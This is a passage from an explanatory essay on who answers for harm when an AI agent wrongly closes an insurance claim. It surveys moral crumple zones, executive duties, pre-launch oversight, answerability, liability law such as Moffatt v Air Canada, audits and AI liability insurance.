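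*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the replies into three groups. Fatalists think nobody can close the gap, deflationists think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty, and a middle group proposes new forms of responsibility.

For insurance claims, the deflationists seem mostly right. It was predictable that the software would misread some estimates and that some customers would miss an email, even if nobody could have predicted that it would misread this particular estimate. Several people could have prevented the driver's loss, and each could easily assume that somebody else would. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the more realistic danger, which is that responsibility becomes too diffuse to have much force.

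Responsibility can be missing in several ways. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, lists separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, the driver may find that nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain what happened, no institution has to account for it publicly, and nobody feels obliged to prevent the next case. She also wants her €2,530 back, which she could get even if those four gaps remained.

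### The moral crumple zone

When nobody signed off, in practice people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

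Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although the driver may well have been looking at her phone, Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

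The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. This suggests that investigating carefully before assigning blame can protect the operator. Elish writes about how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability.

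Green describes a similar case in government. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but he places more responsibility on the chief for choosing to use the system and on the technology companies for choosing to sell it.

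### Would a signature have helped?

If the insurer had required a sign-off before the agent closed a file, the driver's file would have a handler's name on it. With 18 minutes for the case, the handler would probably have called the driver and learned about the unread email. If the handler had closed the file anyway, it would be fair to ask her why.

With 24 seconds to review the closure, the handler would probably have approved it, and the insurer could then have disciplined her and left the agent unchanged. In that case, her signature would have created a moral crumple zone. Elish gives the example of Tesla, which proposed in 2015 that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal, which would make them responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned.

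European law doesn't fully prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on a handler's screen does little if her employer gives her 24 seconds per file.

A signature therefore closes the gap only if the person signing could realistically have refused. If she couldn't, the people who designed her job should answer for the result. Most of the main proposals are meant to hold them or the company itself responsible, and differ mainly in what they require someone to do.

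| Proposal | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-manager duties | A named executive | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Institutional oversight | The agency that wants the system | Show beforehand that the system and its reviewers work |
| Institutionalised distrust | Several separate overseers | Check one another |
| Strict moral answerability | Whoever set the agent's limits | Explain the harm, even without being at fault |
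| Liability | The company | Pay for the loss |
| Appeal and redress | The company, after a complaint | Give reasons and put the mistake right |
| Audit and incident reporting | Outside auditors and the company | Reconstruct failures and disclose them |

### A named executive

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes financial firms, including insurers, state in writing what each top executive is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but must show she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

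If our driver's insurer were British, the regulator would be more interested in the executive in charge of claims than in the handler. It could ask whether she knew that the agent could close files, who had tested this, and what reports she received. One wrongly closed file almost certainly wouldn't lead to a fine, but 2,000 that she had never asked about might.

An insurer could respond by making this executive the scapegoat instead of the handler, though she may understand the model no better. However, she can delay the launch, hire testers or switch the agent off, and the law requires her to take reasonable steps rather than have perfect knowledge.

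The regime has led to at least one penalty in a similar situation. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined the former chief information officer of TSB bank £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and he hadn't done enough to make sure an outside supplier was ready. An executive who buys a claims agent from a software firm has a comparable duty to check it. The evidence that the regime changes everyday conduct is weaker. In a review the authority published in 2020, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had a positive effect on behaviour, but they were reporting on themselves to their own regulator.

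It isn't clear what counts as a reasonable step with AI. The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests* reports that about three quarters of British financial firms use AI in core operations, including claims handling. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). The law firm Linklaters points out that new standards would overlap with existing ones (*FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*). The FCA had already issued an update in 2024 on how its framework applies to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*,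 2026).

Worked examples seem worth some overlap. An executive would learn more from a page on how to test what an agent does with unanswered emails than from another reminder that she is accountable. But the driver gets no money when an executive is fined.

### Proof before adoption

Green would make institutions answer for a system before they use it. Because the evidence on human reviewers is poor, he wants to replace the routine requirement for human oversight with *institutional oversight*, which has two stages.

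In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm has to justify it in writing. Green argues that some uses, including police facial recognition, should be off limits however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can run mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless trials show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

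Any human oversight must also pass testing. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on laypeople, then testing people like the agency's own staff, and continuing to monitor them after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval to use surveillance technology since 2018.

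He wrote this for governments, but some places have public motor insurers, so suppose our driver's insurer is public. Before launch, its staff would have to run the agent on old claims and show that handlers catch its mistakes. Someone would probably notice the closed files if the trial included customers who don't answer emails, but if it used only straightforward claims, the council could approve a report that never mentioned those files.

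An obvious objection is delay. If an agent would correctly pay 300 people a day within minutes, a year of hearings would keep them waiting, and the staff handling their claims in the meantime also make mistakes. Green doesn't treat the existing arrangement as the only alternative, and he limits the procedure to high-stakes decisions. This partly answers the objection, since an agency could start paying windscreen claims while it tests refusals. The agency would still have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new system and needs approval again.

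When Green wrote, he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before launch, so there was no record of how well his proposal works. But a trial could well have exposed Michigan's averaging error before the first accusation.

Green also wants to limit how much blame front-line staff take. He argues that if managers adopt a bad system without evidence that anyone can oversee it, they shouldn't be able to blame the staff for failing to do so. He doesn't want to make staff immune, so a handler who ignored a clear warning would still have to answer for it.

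### Checking the overseers

Tests before launch can show that reviewers are capable, but reviewers can later become careless or acquire reasons to look away. Laux, who co-wrote the account that compares oversight to gates and switches, proposes building distrust of overseers into the system, which he calls *institutionalised distrust*. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and separate powers are designed on the assumption that officials may misbehave.

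Laux applies this to the people who can change a decision before it takes effect and to those who check it afterwards. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. He derives six principles, which for the claims agent could mean the following:

- *Justification*: the insurer shows that its reviewers and auditors are competent.
- *Periodical mandates*: it changes auditors every few years, so that they don't depend on keeping its business.
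- *Collective decisions*: several people decide whether to keep using a doubtful rule.
- *Limited powers*: the auditor doesn't report to the head of motor claims.
- *Accountability*: the driver can take the matter to court.
- *Transparency*: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

An independent auditor could well have found the driver's file. The head of motor claims may welcome a rise in closed files, but an auditor with no stake in the payout figures might ask why 60 customers stopped replying.

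Laux admits that the principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years takes her experience with her, and groups can amplify their members' errors. He also notes that two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, so if the AI Act's rule that two people verify a biometric match were meant to improve judgement, it would have to require a third person.

Oversight doesn't need a perfect final checker if the checkers make different mistakes. If a reviewer, an internal auditor and an outside auditor each miss 40% of faults independently, only 6.4% of faults get past all three. But if all three rely on a log that lists the driver's claim as "withdrawn", they could all miss the same 40%. Using different evidence, such as calls to customers, therefore matters more than having many checkers. The proposal rests on democratic theory rather than trials, so nobody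 knows how large its effect would be.

### Answering without being at fault

None of this gives the driver an explanation. Baum and colleagues think the person who set the agent's normative agenda owes her one, a duty they call *strict moral answerability*.

People are answerable, in their sense, if others can rightly demand reasons from them. Someone can be answerable without being to blame. The head of motor claims could justify closing the file by showing that it was the right decision. She could offer an excuse by accepting that it was wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. She could also show that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these defences holds, she owes the driver an acknowledgement or apology, and blame may be appropriate.

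The driver has a right to an answer even if the insurer can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning. The insurer would not fulfil its duty by saying that the computer did it for reasons the insurer can't determine.

The most disputed part is that this duty applies even if the head of motor claims did everything well. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for something only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If she couldn't have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The head of motor claims may have had no chance to stop this closure, but she had an earlier chance, when she wrote the agenda, to take precautions against wrongful closures in general.

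The reply works if being answerable only means having to explain. It would be unfair to punish her for an unforeseeable accident, but having to explain it to the driver isn't a punishment. She accepted the authority to set the limits, and the driver had no say in them.

More than one party can also be fully responsible. If a software fault made the agent misread the estimate, the software firm has to answer for it too, and the head of motor claims is no less responsible. Baum and colleagues say that responsibility isn't divided up like a pie. The parties in the table therefore can't escape it by blaming each other, although somebody still has to decide whom the driver should call first.

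More practically, explanations can become empty. In an earlier example, an agent that handled 400 claims a day made a mistake in about 12 of them. At 20 minutes per mistake, the head of motor claims would spend four hours a day explaining, and she would soon be tempted to send a standard letter. She could instead use the burden as a reason to fix the agenda. Which she does probably depends on whether anyone reads her explanations.

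Baum and colleagues leave compensation to the law. They also don't cover cases where agents from several companies interact, such as when the insurer's agent negotiates with the garage's. Their argument is philosophical, and nobody has shown that strict answerability reduces errors.

### Making the company pay

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. But a page on the airline's website said passengers couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

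Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

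The case's importance is easy to overstate. The tribunal found the airline liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Business Law Today points out that the decision doesn't come from a court. In an email to colleagues, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

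Our driver is in a stronger position than Moffatt because she has an insurance contract. If her policy covers the damage, the insurer owes her for the repair even if it chose its agent carefully. She doesn't need to explain how the software works or show that an employee was at fault. Whether she can also recover the €630 for the rental car depends on her policy and national law.

Liability therefore closes much of the gap for her, but it may do little to prevent the next mistake. Honouring the chatbot's answer would have cost Air Canada about 651 dollars. Losing the case cost it only 161 dollars more, apart from staff time and embarrassment. If one misled passenger in 20 claims and wins, the airline pays an average of about 41 dollars per misled passenger, far less than honouring every answer would cost. An insurer that wrongly closes files has the same incentive. The incentive changes if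 a regulator makes the company repay everyone affected, or if customers can sue as a group.

#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The driver might also sue the software firm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of AI agents have to consider. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, or presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

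The directive won't help our driver, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A wrongly refused claim, an inflated price and a declined loan are normally economic losses.

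A patient who falls after an insurer's software wrongly ends her rehabilitation has suffered a kind of damage that can qualify for compensation. She would still have to prove that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her fall.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. For most wrong decisions about money, people in the EU therefore still depend on contracts, national law and data protection rules.

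### Reasons and redress

Few people will sue over €2,530, so a working appeal may help the driver more than a strong legal claim. Any right she has to human intervention is of little use here, because the agent never notified her that it had made a decision, and her app shows only that the claim is closed.

A useful duty would first require the insurer to notify the claimant whenever a claim ends without full payment, whatever the insurer calls that outcome. The notice should tell her that the software read €7,900 and requested a new estimate, and that she can reopen the claim with one reply. If the insurer agrees that it made a mistake, it should pay for the repair and the rental car and correct any fraud flag it has passed on.

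All of this still depends on the victim finding the error. The insurer can make up for this by looking for similar cases after each successful appeal. When it reopens the driver's file, it can search for every claim the agent closed after a single unanswered email.

Michigan's recheck is the best evidence for such searches, because it reversed far more fraud findings than appeals had settled. But the agency began it only under outside pressure, so a company probably won't start one unless a regulator can order it to.

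### Audits and incident reports

The insurer has to know what happened before it can answer the driver. Most audits examine a system in general, using material such as its documents and test results. *AUDITA* proposes auditing the event instead. An auditor would examine records of what the agent did and who authorized it, then work out which actions caused the harm.

She could rerun the driver's claim with one thing changed. If the agent closes the file in 80 of 100 reruns with the misread estimate and in none with the correct one, the misreading was a cause. If she instead adds a rule that a person must approve closures, and a handler who gets the file calls the driver, the missing rule was a cause too. The audit makes it much harder for the software firm or the insurer to deny its part, but it can't settle how they should divide the bill.

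Working out who answers for an agent's action requires records. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If the agent can close a file, the inventory would list that action, and someone reading it might ask who approves closures.

If the insurer had to report to its regulator any fault that affected more than, say, 50 customers, other insurers using the same agent could learn of it and check their own closed files. But a company can report only the faults it notices, and it has reasons not to look for them. It may also choose and pay its own auditor. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the auditor and penalising unreported faults more heavily than reported ones.

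Experience with compulsory audits is not encouraging. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so outsiders couldn't tell which were exempt and which were breaking the law. A requirement to audit claims agents would need a public list of the companies it covers.

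### Liability insurance as private regulation

Companies that use AI agents often want insurance against the damage the agents cause, and insurers can set conditions for providing it. PYMNTS suggests that insurers could become AI's "unlikely private regulators", because cover and premiums may increasingly depend on permission controls, human approval thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. Our driver's insurer would be buying this cover from another company.

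An insurance policy covering an insurer's AI agent might require a person to approve any payment above €600 and the agent to keep complete logs. If the insurer raised the limit to €5,000 without asking the seller of the policy, it could lose its cover. Losing cover would be a quicker penalty than most laws provide, and the seller has its own money at risk.

It is unclear how far this has gone. Diana Kelley, a security executive, told Hurley in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* that she expects insurers to want human approval before an agent sends sensitive data outside the company, access limited to what the task needs, and a record of the agent's inputs, tools and outputs. Her company sells security for AI agents, so it would benefit from such requirements. Two of the insurers in Hurley's article don't sell separate AI cover. One of them, At-Bay, deliberately doesn't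 mention AI in its policies because it cares whether a customer had a loss, not whether AI caused it.

Other insurers are excluding AI losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion could make a company more careful, because the company would bear the whole loss. But a small company whose agent harms thousands of people may be unable to pay them.

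Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs €1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten happen each year, and premiums of €15,000 per company cover the losses in roughly 19 years out of 20. If all the companies depend on one model and it fails for all of them at once, the average yearly loss is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes €1 billion and has collected only €15 million. Approval limits and logs at each company would reduce the damage from such a failure, but they wouldn't make the failures independent.

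Many businesses already want insurance that covers AI. Hurley cites a survey of 600 business insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurers' group, in which more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey doesn't show that such cover makes agents safer.

Insurance may not help our driver much, for two reasons. First, an underwriter can easily check whether a company has a sign-off rule but not whether anyone reads the files, so the policy's conditions could produce more 24-second signatures. The underwriter could instead ask how often reviewers catch planted errors, if she were willing to pay for the tests. Second, she cares about losses that turn into claims against the policy. An agent that wrongly pays out €240,000 in a day creates a large claim, but one that wrongly closes the files of 100 customers who then give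 up creates none, so neither the insurer nor the company it insures has a financial reason to look for those customers.
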